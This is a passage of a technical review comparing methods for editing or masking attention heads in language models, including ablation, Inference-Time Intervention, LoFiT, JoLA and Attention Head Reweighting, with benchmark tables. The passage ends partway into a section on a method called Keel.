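Here y lists the accuracy in each test, b is the normal accuracy, and Φ is a table with a 1 wherever a test removed a head. The unknown x lists each head's effect, and ε is the remaining error. There are far more heads than tests, so many different x would fit. The researchers choose one by penalizing the total size of its entries, which pushes most of them to zero. This works if only a few heads have large effects and those effects roughly add up. For school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, 100 tests found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 48 points. Testing all 1,024 heads individually found five whose removal lowered it by about the same amount. A step-by-step search with 5,120 tests found a set whose removal lowered it by 55 points.

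The table shows the average change over three runs, in percentage points, after removing the top five heads for each skill. The last column shows how removing the maths heads affected results on four general tests.

| Model | Maths | Python code | Swearing | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −6.9 | −73.0 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −11.7 | −80.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −60.5 | −34.9 | −61.2 | −1.0 |
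| Qwen2.5-14B | −23.3 | −36.0 | −32.6 | −0.2 |

Bair and colleagues say that larger models depend more heavily on a few heads. That holds for maths in the Llama models but not in the Qwen models, where the 14-billion-parameter model lost much less maths performance than the model half its size.

The evidence is strongest for maths. Two heads in Llama-3.1-8B account for 35 points of the loss, and earlier research had independently found that they tend to attend to the two numbers in a sum. Switching off the five heads also reduced accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points. That test is multiple-choice, like the general tests, so the loss can't just reflect trouble with writing long answers. That remains a possible explanation for the loss on code, because both coding tests require the model to write programs.

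Format does matter in some cases. In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to chance on MMLU and a test of hazardous knowledge but did not affect three other general tests. The researchers think this head handles multiple-choice knowledge questions rather than any one subject. They also found a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, and left them out of the lists for particular skills. Removing one of these from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by 81 points and its code score by 63, and often made the model repeat itself.

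The lists are not very stable. With 100 tests, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five maths heads found by testing each head separately, and with 300 tests it recovered about half. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads matter much, so the rest of the list is filled by heads with small effects. When they kept the important heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so the important heads are necessary but far from sufficient.

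Removing random heads can also do considerable damage. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studied retrieval heads, which find and copy information from the prompt. Masking 50 of them in Llama-3.1-8B reduced average accuracy on maths problems in four languages from 60.7% to 13.1%, but masking 50 random heads also reduced it to 42.0%. Removal is more informative when different heads cause different failures. According to *Translation Heads* (2026), removing one small group of heads makes models mix languages mid-sentence, and removing another makes their translations fluent but inaccurate. Removing heads can also improve accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, masking the heads that make a model rely on irrelevant text in its prompt raised accuracy on prompts with such text by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six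 models. On prompts without such text, the same mask lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

### How much a mask can teach

A mask can only switch heads off, so the remaining heads and feed-forward layers must already be able to compute any task the masked model performs. This makes masking better evidence of elicitation than a trained vector, and much better than fine-tuning. But a mask is also trained, and it can hold a fair amount of information. There are about 2⁷²⁵ ways to switch off 200 of 1,024 heads, so the mask for translating into Chinese can hold up to about 725 bits, while identifying one of 35 known tasks takes just over five bits.

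The extra capacity is too small to store the answers. Picking one word out of a thousand takes about ten bits, so 725 bits could hold some 70 antonyms. With the antonym mask, the model answered correctly for 76 of 100 words that were not in the mask's training data, so the model's weights must supply the antonyms. However, the mask is large enough to store the length, format and style of the answers in its training data. For example, in *AHAMask*, a transcription mask trained only on audiobooks had a word error rate of 4.0% on recorded talks, compared with 3.7% for the ordinary instruction. Adding more varied recordings to the training data closed the gap.

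The hardest case to classify is the base version of Qwen2Audio on judging whether two clips have the same speaker. It was right 49% of the time with an instruction and 86% with a mask, while the fine-tuned version reached 79% with an instruction. The base model clearly had the information needed to compare voices. But training the mask took more than half a million labelled pairs, and choosing which parts of a network to keep is itself a way of programming it. The mask may have uncovered a skill that the instruction failed to trigger, or it may have assembled one from parts that the model had never used together. Training a mask on a task that the model cannot have seen before, such as a newly invented code, would help show how much a model can learn through masking.

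## Adding learned vectors to selected heads

Unlike a mask, an offset vector can add something no head would have produced for a given input, and it can store more information from its training data. Researchers developed three such methods between 2023 and 2025, each relying more on training than the last. Inference-Time Intervention computes its vectors from averages, LoFiT trains them, and JoLA also learns which heads to edit.

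### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues used Inference-Time Intervention to try to stop the seven-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model from repeating popular misconceptions. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what scholars once thought about the shape of the Earth. Each question comes with several true and false answers, giving 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs. The method has five steps.

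1. Run the model on every pair and record each head's output r at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from r whether the answer is true. Many heads' probes did no better than a coin toss on held-out pairs, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. The main experiments used 48 of the model's 1,024 heads.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average on true ones. Call the direction of this difference θ, and the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it σ.
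5. While the model writes an answer, replace r with r + ασθ in each chosen head, at every new token.

The strength α was 15 in the main experiments. Suppose a head's outputs average 0.2 along θ for false answers and 0.6 for true ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The offset then adds 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, nearly 19 times the difference between the two averages. This pushes the head's output well past its average for true answers and far outside its usual range.

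The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The table gives results for methods that used 5% of the questions.

| Method | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% |
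| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Worked examples and intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% |

The offsets beat full fine-tuning but not a prompt with worked examples. On the multiple-choice version of the test, they raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The method did better with more data and with models already trained to follow instructions. Using half of the questions at a time, it raised the combined score of Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

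Li and colleagues tested whether the direction matters. A random direction gave a combined score of 31.2%, compared with 42.3% for the difference between averages and 30.5% for the unedited model. Editing every head gave 35.4% at the best strength for that version. Neither test used randomly chosen heads, so the results show that editing few heads helps, but not that the probes found the right ones.

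### LoFiT trains the vectors

LoFiT, the method of Yin and colleagues, has two stages. The first selects heads by giving each one a vector A of scales, with one number for every component of its output. The model's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the scales:

r becomes (1 + A) ⊙ r

loss = prediction error + λ Σ|A|

The symbol ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication. The second term of the loss adds up the sizes of all the scales, so training pushes unhelpful ones towards zero. The researchers then rank the heads by the length of A and keep the top 3% or 10%. In the second stage, they discard the scales and train one offset v for each selected head, so that r becomes r + v at every token.

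In Llama 2-7B, each of the 1,024 heads has an output of 128 numbers. The first stage therefore trains 131,072 scales, and the second trains 4,096 offsets if it edits 32 heads. Only the offsets remain in the finished model, and the small parameter counts in the paper include only them. Both stages together still train about 3% as many numbers as the LoRA version used for comparison.

Yin and colleagues tested Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on three tasks with little training data: TruthfulQA (326 training questions), MQuAKE (134) and CLUTRR (300). In MQuAKE, the model has to imagine that some fact is different and answer a question that depends on it. In CLUTRR, it reads a short story about a family and has to say how two of the characters are related. For TruthfulQA, they trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, because ordinary fine-tuning had worked poorly for Li and colleagues.

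The next table gives average scores with 3% of heads edited. Representation Engineering (RepE) computes vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts and adds them to a whole layer.

| Model | Zero-shot | Inference-Time Intervention | RepE | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 40.8 | 49.1 | 53.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 2-7B | 38.8 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 2-13B | 40.9 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 74.6 |

TruthfulQA counts twice in these averages, once for each of its two scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct answer a higher probability than any false one. MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all the true answers together. LoFiT had the highest score on every task in every model.

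### Most of the gain does not depend on the heads

LoFiT differs from Inference-Time Intervention in which heads it edits and which vectors it adds. Yin and colleagues also trained offsets on heads chosen in other ways, including at random, so the effects of these two differences can be separated. The table averages their results over the three models and three tasks, using only MC1 for TruthfulQA.

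| How the heads were chosen | Where the vectors came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 38.5 |
| Probes | Averages (Inference-Time Intervention) | 47.6 |
| At random | Training | 69.4 |
| Probes | Training | 71.9 |
| Learned scales (LoFiT) | Training | 73.4 |

Adding learned offsets raises the score from 38.5 to 73.4 on selected heads and to 69.4 on random heads, so random heads give about 89% of the improvement. Training the vectors matters far more than selecting the heads, which adds only 4 points. On the heads selected with probes, replacing computed vectors with trained ones adds 24 points.

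The way head outputs add up in the residual stream helps explain why random heads do so well. The offsets in a layer sum to one constant vector, so the choice of heads only determines which layers receive a vector and which directions it can point in. Each head of Llama 2-7B contributes 128 dimensions out of 4,096. Training can evidently find a useful vector within most of these restrictions, whatever the head was doing before.

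Random heads deliver 98% of the gain on CLUTRR, 90% on MQuAKE and 78% on TruthfulQA. In Llama 2-7B, selected heads beat random ones on TruthfulQA by 58.1% to 46.6%. A poor selection method can also do worse than random choice. In Llama 2-13B, choosing heads by the length of offsets from an earlier round of training gave 40.1% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 54.3% for random heads.

In another test, they trained offsets for one task on the heads that LoFiT had selected for a different task. This lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE in all three models, by as much as ten points on TruthfulQA. In Llama 2-13B, some of these heads did worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, the source of the heads made little difference. The sets for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads, while selecting heads again for the same task with another random seed produced nearly the same set.

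Yin and colleagues conclude that the selected heads may have quite specific functions. The consistency of the selection supports this, but depth in the model could also be part of the explanation. LoFiT's heads cluster in neighbouring layers, and in the Llama models the clusters for different tasks are at different depths, so heads borrowed from another task may simply be in the wrong layers. A control that draws random heads from the same layers as the selected ones would help settle this. Later experiments test the link between editing and localization more directly by looking for the best possible edit at random heads.

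### Comparison with LoRA and ReFT

Studies of steering seldom include fine-tuning among their comparisons, as Ostermann and colleagues point out. Yin and colleagues are an exception, although they compare LoFiT only with methods that train few parameters and not with full fine-tuning. One of these is ReFT, from *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which edits the residual stream instead of individual heads. Its main version changes the stream h as follows:

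h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R pick out a few directions in the stream, and Rh gives the current position along them. The method replaces this position with Wh + b and leaves every other direction unchanged. Suppose R picks out the first coordinate, h is (3,5), and Wh + b comes to 7. The edited state is then (7,5). Training sets R, W and b. The size of the change depends on h, so it can differ from one input to another, unlike that of an offset.

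The table compares the methods on the same four scores as before, with LoFiT now editing 10% of heads.

| Model | LoFiT | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 75.9 | 77.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 74.1 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | 75.6 | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Numbers in the finished edit (Llama 2-7B) | 12,000 | 4.2 million | 2.1 million |

LoFiT and LoRA are about equal here. On four further datasets of common sense, reading and maths, LoRA was slightly ahead, 62.0 to 60.7 in Llama 2-7B and 70.4 to 69.1 in Llama 2-13B. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks require more of the model's world knowledge, so additional parameters help. With 100 or fewer training examples, LoFiT did better than LoRA on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, and with 300 to 1,000 the two were comparable.

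ReFT's results look weaker than in its original tests, which used much more data. After training on 170,000 commonsense questions, Llama-3 8B averaged 86.6% with ReFT and 80.8% with LoRA. But on maths problems that required written reasoning, LLaMA-7B scored lower with ReFT (42.6%) than with LoRA (46.9%). Wu and colleagues suspect that their edit, which they apply only to tokens in the prompt, loses influence as the answer gets longer. LoFiT, by contrast, adds its offsets at every token the model writes. ReFT also requires a choice of layers, tokens and number of directions. Yin and colleagues searched for good settings, but found ReFT very sensitive to them. This may put it at a disadvantage when there are only a few hundred examples to train and tune on.

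A small edit might also do less damage to a model's other abilities. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA and then gave it questions from three other sources.

| Method | TruthfulQA (MC1) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
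| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

LoFiT improved TruthfulQA the most and lowered none of the other scores. LoRA lowered the TriviaQA score by three points. The results are encouraging, but they come from one model trained on one task, and such results can vary a lot between tests. Inference-Time Intervention lowered all three of the other scores here, but raised all three by 1.5 to 4.7 points in Li and colleagues' own test on the original LLaMA-7B.

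### JoLA learns the heads and the edits together

LoFiT selects heads by how much training wants to scale them and then adds offsets, so its heads may not be the best ones for the edit it finally makes. The user also has to decide how many to keep. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, remove both problems by training everything at once. Their method, JoLA, gives every head a scaling vector m, an offset a, and a gate for each:

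r becomes (1 + gₘm) ⊙ r + gₐa

The gates gₘ and gₐ are single numbers between 0 and 1. If both are 0, the head's output doesn't change, and if both are above 0, the output is scaled and offset. Suppose the head's output r is (2, 1), the scaling vector m is (0.5, −0.2) and the offset vector a is (1, 0). With gₘ = 0 and gₐ = 0.8, the output is only offset and becomes (2.8, 1). With gₘ = 1 and gₐ = 0, it is only scaled and becomes (3, 0.8).

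During training, each gate takes a random value from a distribution that can produce exactly 0. Training adjusts the distribution along with the vectors, and the loss includes a penalty for every gate that is likely to be open:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ [P(gₐ ≠ 0) + P(gₘ ≠ 0)]

All gates start open, and the penalty gradually closes those that don't reduce the prediction error enough. After training, the researchers fix each gate at its average value and drop edits whose gates are close to zero. The gates' distribution comes from pruning research, which uses it to remove parts of a network, but here a closed gate removes only the edit and leaves the head working as before.

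Lai and colleagues tested JoLA on 26 tasks from three benchmarks, with 200 training examples per task. Eight tasks are datasets of commonsense questions, 14 are subjects from the harder exam MMLU-Pro, and four are datasets that require writing, such as turning a table of facts into a sentence. The models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy for the commonsense and MMLU-Pro tasks and, for the writing tasks, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

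| Method | Llama: common sense | Llama: MMLU-Pro | Llama: writing | Qwen: common sense | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Qwen: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 53.7 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 78.7 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 | 19.5 |
| ReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.7 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 11.9 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 51.6 | 24.0 |

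JoLA came first on all six measures, but the size of its lead depends on how the researchers treated the other methods. Tuning each one separately for 26 tasks would have taken too long, so they averaged the results of five settings, including bad ones that a user would try and discard. For LoFiT, half of the learning rates they list are a tenth of the lowest rate that Yin and colleagues used to train offsets. This may be why LoFiT scored below the unedited model on four of the six measures. The comparison is good evidence that JoLA is easier to use without tuning, which is valuable when there are only 200 examples to tune on, but weaker evidence that it would beat a carefully tuned LoFiT.

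JoLA's advantage over LoRA disappears with more data. In the slides for their conference talk on JoLA, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) report results on two commonsense datasets with up to 100,000 examples. JoLA was clearly better with 100 to 1,000 examples and about equal or slightly better with 5,000 to 10,000, but LoRA had a modest lead from 20,000 upwards. LoFiT also compared best with LoRA when data were scarce.

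The gates clearly contribute to JoLA's performance. Removing them, so that every head was edited, made accuracy considerably lower and less stable. Giving each head separate gates for scaling and offset improved results by 0.6 to 3 points over a single shared gate. With Llama on one commonsense dataset, JoLA scored 66%, compared with about 51% for three head-selection methods from pruning research. But Lai and colleagues report no test with random heads, so the gates may help because fewer heads are edited, regardless of which ones. LoFiT's results suggest that this is a serious possibility.

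### Are heads the best place to edit?

Lai and colleagues also compared editing heads with editing a model's bias terms, the outputs of its feed-forward layers and its hidden states. Editing heads worked best, and editing several kinds of component together often made results worse. Adding gates also improved the editing of feed-forward layers, but using gates on both heads and feed-forward layers did worse than editing only one of them. The researchers' explanation is that heads encode relations of meaning that are important for reasoning, while the other parts mostly refine what is already there.

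A simpler explanation, at least for offsets, is that editing heads limits overfitting. A single vector added to the residual stream right after the attention step can make any change that offsets to that layer's heads can make. So if head offsets work better with 200 examples, it is probably because they allow fewer changes. The poor results from editing more components at once fit this explanation.

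Adila and colleagues argue instead for editing at the end of each layer, after the feed-forward network has added its output to the residual stream, because an edit there can alter everything the layer passes on. An edit to the feed-forward output alone misses what comes through attention and from earlier layers. In one Llama model, that output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full stream. Their edits at the end of each layer came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average and beat LoRA and ReFT.

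These edits depend on the input and train 0.04% of the model's parameters, about 200 times the share that Lai and colleagues report for JoLA. So the two findings may apply to different situations, with heads better suited to very small edits on very little data and the full stream better suited to larger edits. Adila and colleagues also found that training weights and activations together could improve on either alone by up to 3.8%, if the two were made to learn different things. This suggests that even a well-placed activation edit doesn't do everything a weight change can.

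Lai and colleagues found that offsets consistently contributed more than scaling, and that the gates for scaling closed more often during training than those for offsets. This seems to count against methods that only scale, such as that of Oikarinen and colleagues, which scales each head by a single number.

### How much is answer format?

Random heads might do so well because the vectors learn, in large part, how to present an answer. Adding a constant vector to almost any head could plausibly push the model towards short answers, or towards writing "option2" and stopping. JoLA's results on WinoGrande show how large this effect can be. Each WinoGrande question asks which of two words fits a gap, so guessing would be right half the time.

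| Llama model | Unedited | LoRA | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.5% | 29.1% | 49.3% |
| 3B | 5.1% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| 8B | 43.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 70B | 29.8% | 56.5% | 70.3% |

All four unedited models score below chance, which must be because many of their answers are not in a form the scoring accepts. JoLA raises the smallest model's accuracy by 47 points, but only to chance. That model learned to give one of the two permitted answers, but there is no evidence in its score that it learned to pick the correct one. The 70-billion-parameter model ends 20 points above chance, so it has some ability to pick the correct answer, though it may have had that ability before training.

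In one example from Lai and colleagues, the unedited Llama model was asked which state of matter has a definite shape and volume. It copied out all four options with slashes between them, much as the prompt had listed the permitted answers, and the scoring counted this as no answer. In a writing task, the prompt gave three facts about a pub called Zizzi. Most of the methods produced paragraphs of invented praise or repeated themselves without stopping, while JoLA wrote one correct sentence.

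LoFiT's results contain a similar effect, but it is harder to measure. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The MQuAKE prompt is just a question, so a model may reply with a full sentence and get no credit even if the sentence is right. MQuAKE has the lowest zero-shot score, 23% on average, and the largest gain, 50 points. The CLUTRR prompt ends mid-sentence and needs only a word such as "sister" to complete it, and the zero-shot score is 63%. MC1 is scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a set of provided answers, so the format of a written answer can't explain the gain there. Random heads also recover the smallest share of the gain on MC1.

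Style could still play a part in the TruthfulQA results, because true answers to trick questions often deny or qualify something, and a model could learn to prefer such wording without knowing more facts. Yin and colleagues found that some of the trained offsets favoured the words "actual", "except" and "rarely". For CLUTRR, they favoured family terms such as "cousin" and "uncle", which would help a model give the right kind of answer but not pick the right relative.

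Worked examples in the prompt would be a better baseline than zero-shot prompting, because they show the model the format without any training. Li and colleagues included this baseline, and it beat their offsets. The main comparisons for LoFiT and JoLA start from zero-shot scores. Another useful control would be to train the vectors on wrong answers in the right format. Any improvement that remained would be due to format.

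LoFiT changes more than the form and style of some answers. Asked who directed *Return of the Jedi*, the unedited Llama 2-7B named George Lucas, and so did the version with Inference-Time Intervention. With LoFiT, the model correctly named Richard Marquand and added that he died in 1987. This question was not in the training data, so the name must have come from the model's own weights. This is only one example, selected by the researchers, but it is what one would expect if the offsets brought out knowledge the model already had.

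## One learned number per head

LoFiT and JoLA train at least one vector for every head they edit. In Attention Head Reweighting, Oikarinen and colleagues train a single number per head, which can make the head's contribution larger or smaller but can't change its content. These scales are the finished edit, whereas LoFiT uses scales only to choose which heads to edit.

### The method

If h(x) is what head h normally adds to the residual stream x, the attention step becomes:

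x′ = x + Σ (1 + βₕ) h(x)

Every β starts at 0. A β of −1 switches the head off, as a binary mask would, and a β of 1 doubles its output. Training adjusts only the β values, using this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(right answer | prompt, β) + λ‖β‖

The second term penalises the overall size of the β values. Oikarinen and colleagues use two versions. L1 adds up the absolute values, and L2 takes the square root of the sum of squares, so two heads with β values of 0.3 and −0.4 have a penalty of 0.7 under L1 and 0.5 under L2. L1 tends to leave β at exactly 0 for most heads, which makes it easier to see which ones matter. The researchers used L1 to analyse heads and L2 for their main results. On film reviews with Llama-3.2-3B, the two gave accuracies within 0.6 points of each other.

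In Llama-3.2-1B, the method trains 512 numbers, while rank-1 LoRA trains 106,496. AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that decides during training which matrices get a higher rank, trains 213,056. IA3, which learns a separate scale for many individual components of the model's activations, trains 147,456.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

With ten labelled examples, the obvious way to train is to show the model one at a time. Oikarinen and colleagues instead put ten examples in each training prompt, after a short instruction that names the possible labels. The model has to predict every label from the text before it:

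loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th text and yᵢ is its label. The model predicts the first label with no preceding examples and the tenth with nine. If there are only ten training examples, each prompt contains all of them in a new random order.

Training with examples in the input is an older idea. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) describes adding one random example from each class to every training input. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) applies a similar approach to labelling parts of a text.

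In tests on film reviews and phishing links, training on prompts with examples raised accuracy by about 10 points for every method, including LoRA. When the researchers trained on one example at a time, no method beat the unedited model with examples in its prompt. They therefore used such prompts for all methods in the main comparison.

A model adapted with Attention Head Reweighting still gets an instruction and examples in its prompt, and the β values help it use them better. A function vector or a task mask, by contrast, can replace the examples.

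### Results with 10 to 100 examples

The models were GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The six tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, news by topic, tweets by emotion, web addresses as phishing or legitimate, comments as toxic or benign, and prompts as jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) or benign. Each result is an average over ten random seeds, each with a different set of training examples.

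To choose settings such as the learning rate, the researchers used only the training examples. With ten examples, they trained on eight and checked the result on the other two. They did this five times, holding out a different pair each time. The accuracy estimate is noisy, but someone with only ten examples can't do much better. The table shows average accuracy over all models and tasks.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
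|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 68.27% | 73.62% | 77.32% | 80.70% | 83.05% |
| AdaLoRA | 71.22% | 75.55% | 77.47% | 80.03% | 82.70% |
| IA3 | 67.88% | 73.14% | 77.83% | 79.81% | 81.27% |
| Attention Head Reweighting | 74.95% | 77.69% | 79.83% | 81.34% | 82.68% |

Attention Head Reweighting leads by almost four points with ten examples, but LoRA matches it by 100. Oikarinen and colleagues report that other methods win from about 300 examples. They attribute this to the narrow range of changes that scaling heads allows, which prevents overfitting when data are scarce but limits performance when there are enough data to train a more flexible edit. IA3's results fit this explanation. It also works by scaling, but it trains hundreds of times as many numbers and did no better than LoRA with ten examples.

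With ten examples, the method came first on all four tasks with two possible labels. Its largest leads over the next-best method were on toxic comments (72.8% against 64.8%), jailbreaks (79.7% against 72.9%) and phishing (79.4% against 73.6%). It came second or third on news topics, which have four labels, and on emotions, which have six.

Part of the lead comes from competing methods whose training went badly wrong. On toxic comments, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.8% after LoRA training on ten examples, but 83.2% with ten examples in its prompt and no training. Some of the ten LoRA runs must have damaged the model. The paper lists learning rates of 0.03 and 0.003, which are high for LoRA, and lower rates might have narrowed the gap.

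### Comparison with doing nothing

The table of averages omits the simplest alternative, putting the examples in the prompt without changing the model, but the paper's detailed results include it. Averaging those results over the six tasks gives the following accuracies with ten examples.

| Model | Examples in the prompt only | Attention Head Reweighting | LoRA | AdaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.5% | 63.7% | 55.7% | 60.3% |
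| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3% | 74.7% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 81.8% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| Average | 72.3% | 75.0% | 68.3% | 71.2% |

On average, the models did worse after training with LoRA or AdaLoRA than with no training. Attention Head Reweighting improved on the unedited models by 2.7 points, but the whole gain came from the two weaker models. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, putting ten examples in the prompt without any training worked best.

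The comparison with 100 examples covers only the three newer models, because prompts that long don't fit in GPT-2 XL's context window. Putting all 100 examples in the prompt averaged 83.3%, Attention Head Reweighting 84.0% and LoRA 84.5%. The results differed widely between tasks. On emotions, Attention Head Reweighting beat the long prompt by four to eight points in all three models, while on jailbreaks Llama-3.2-1B scored 97.0% with the long prompt and 90.6% with reweighting. An edited model also takes less compute to run than one given the long prompt, if its own prompts keep to the ten examples used in training.

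GPT-2 XL's results bear on whether scaling heads teaches a model something new or elicits what it can already do. On phishing links it scored 50.8% with examples alone, no better than guessing, and 66.5% after its heads were rescaled, so it evidently had some relevant information that it wasn't using. On toxic comments it scored 61.1% with examples, and the score hardly varied between seeds, as if the model gave nearly every comment the same label. Scaling heads did not help on this task. It gave 59.5% with ten training examples and 59.3% with 100, while AdaLoRA reached 64.2% with 100. This result would be expected if scaling can only bring out what some head already computes, though a five-point difference on one task is modest evidence.

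### What the learned numbers reveal

A list of 512 numbers is much easier to inspect than a LoRA correction. Oikarinen and colleagues used the L1 penalty when training Llama-3.2-1B on phishing links. With 100 training examples, changing a single head raised accuracy by about two points, and changing five raised it by about four. Accuracy generally kept rising as more heads changed, so a few heads account for a useful part of the gain but not all of it.

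They then compared the β values across four tasks: film reviews, news, emotions and phishing. Heads 3 and 14 in layer 15 received large positive values on every task. To check whether these heads help with in-context learning in general, the researchers set the two β values by hand and left every other head unchanged.

| The two heads | Average accuracy on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Switched off (β = −1) | 66.81% |
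| Unchanged (β = 0) | 70.68% |
| Doubled (β = 1) | 71.67% |

The test is evidence that the two heads help on all four tasks. It would be stronger with a control that removed random heads, since this can also reduce accuracy. Doubling the two heads' outputs added only one point, so most of the gain from training must come from other heads or from finding better values. Both heads are in layer 15, the model's last, so only one feed-forward layer comes between them and the answer. They may simply make the labels in the prompt more likely, which would help on any classification task.

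Most of the other changed heads were specific to one task. Head 11 in layer 14 was the only head whose number training raised substantially for phishing links but not for the other three tasks. When the model is about to answer, this head attends only to the word "Phishing" in the prompt. On other tasks, its attention shows no clear pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues believe it specializes in detecting phishing.

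The head's attention pattern is weak evidence for that, because the head attends to "Phishing" whether or not the current address is a phishing link. It might be comparing the new address with earlier ones labeled "Phishing", since the state at a label can contain information about the example before it. But it might only track one of the two label words, in which case amplifying the head would correct a tendency to choose one label too often. Replacing "Phishing" with an arbitrary label such as "B" would help distinguish these explanations.

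A head's β value also may not reflect a fixed role. Nam and colleagues fitted their gates to the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, and found that 57% of heads looked helpful for common-sense questions in at least one of ten runs, but only 4% did in all ten. For maths, the figures were 81% and 38%. Oikarinen and colleagues averaged β over ten seeds and several penalty strengths, so heads that stand out on all four tasks are unlikely to be accidents of one run. But the average doesn't show in how many runs a task-specific head, such as the one for phishing, was raised.

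### Effects on other tasks

To check whether the edit damages other abilities, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on phishing links and tested it on film reviews, news and emotions. With ten training examples, every method except Attention Head Reweighting significantly lowered accuracy on both phishing and the other tasks. With 30 examples, most methods improved accuracy on phishing but lost some on the other tasks. Attention Head Reweighting slightly improved accuracy on the other tasks as well.

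The improvement is plausible because training raises the numbers for the same two heads on every task. But in all four tasks the model chooses a label after reading examples, so these are the tasks most likely to benefit from each other's edits. The experiment doesn't show how the edits affect the model's writing or factual knowledge.

### Why classification suits a small edit

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method only on classification. In early trials, they found it more effective for tasks with simple outputs, and they expect it to be less suitable for tasks that require fine control over the model's output, especially if no existing head is relevant.

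Research on an even smaller edit suggests one reason. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The numbers control the strength of fixed, random changes to the model's weight matrices, and there can be so few because several matrices share each number. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it to only 83%, and needed edits 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

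Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details of wording and layout, and supervised training doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest. The model has to store them all, which takes many parameters. A reward for the right answer contains much less information, but all of it concerns the task. Classification labels are similar. Choosing among six emotions takes at most 2.6 bits, and Oikarinen and colleagues train only on the first token of each label. Scaling heads may therefore work poorly for longer outputs partly because of the supervised training, and not only because scaling is a limited kind of edit. Training the β values with reinforcement learning would test this.

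The result also shows that a very small edit need not target attention heads specifically, since the 13 numbers change feed-forward layers too. Some of the gain may be due to format. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different evaluation, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% on the school problems with 13 numbers. It gained more on the harder MATH problems, rising from 64.6% to 74.6%.

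### Keel: one head, scaled by 1.5

Scaling a single head can also help with long answers, if a single head can influence the problem. In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, repair two small models that reason about images. The larger one, Qwen3.5-2B, often repeats itself until it reaches its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. On 512 practice questions, 29% of its responses hit the limit, and most of those ended in a loop. When it finished, it was right 88% of the time.

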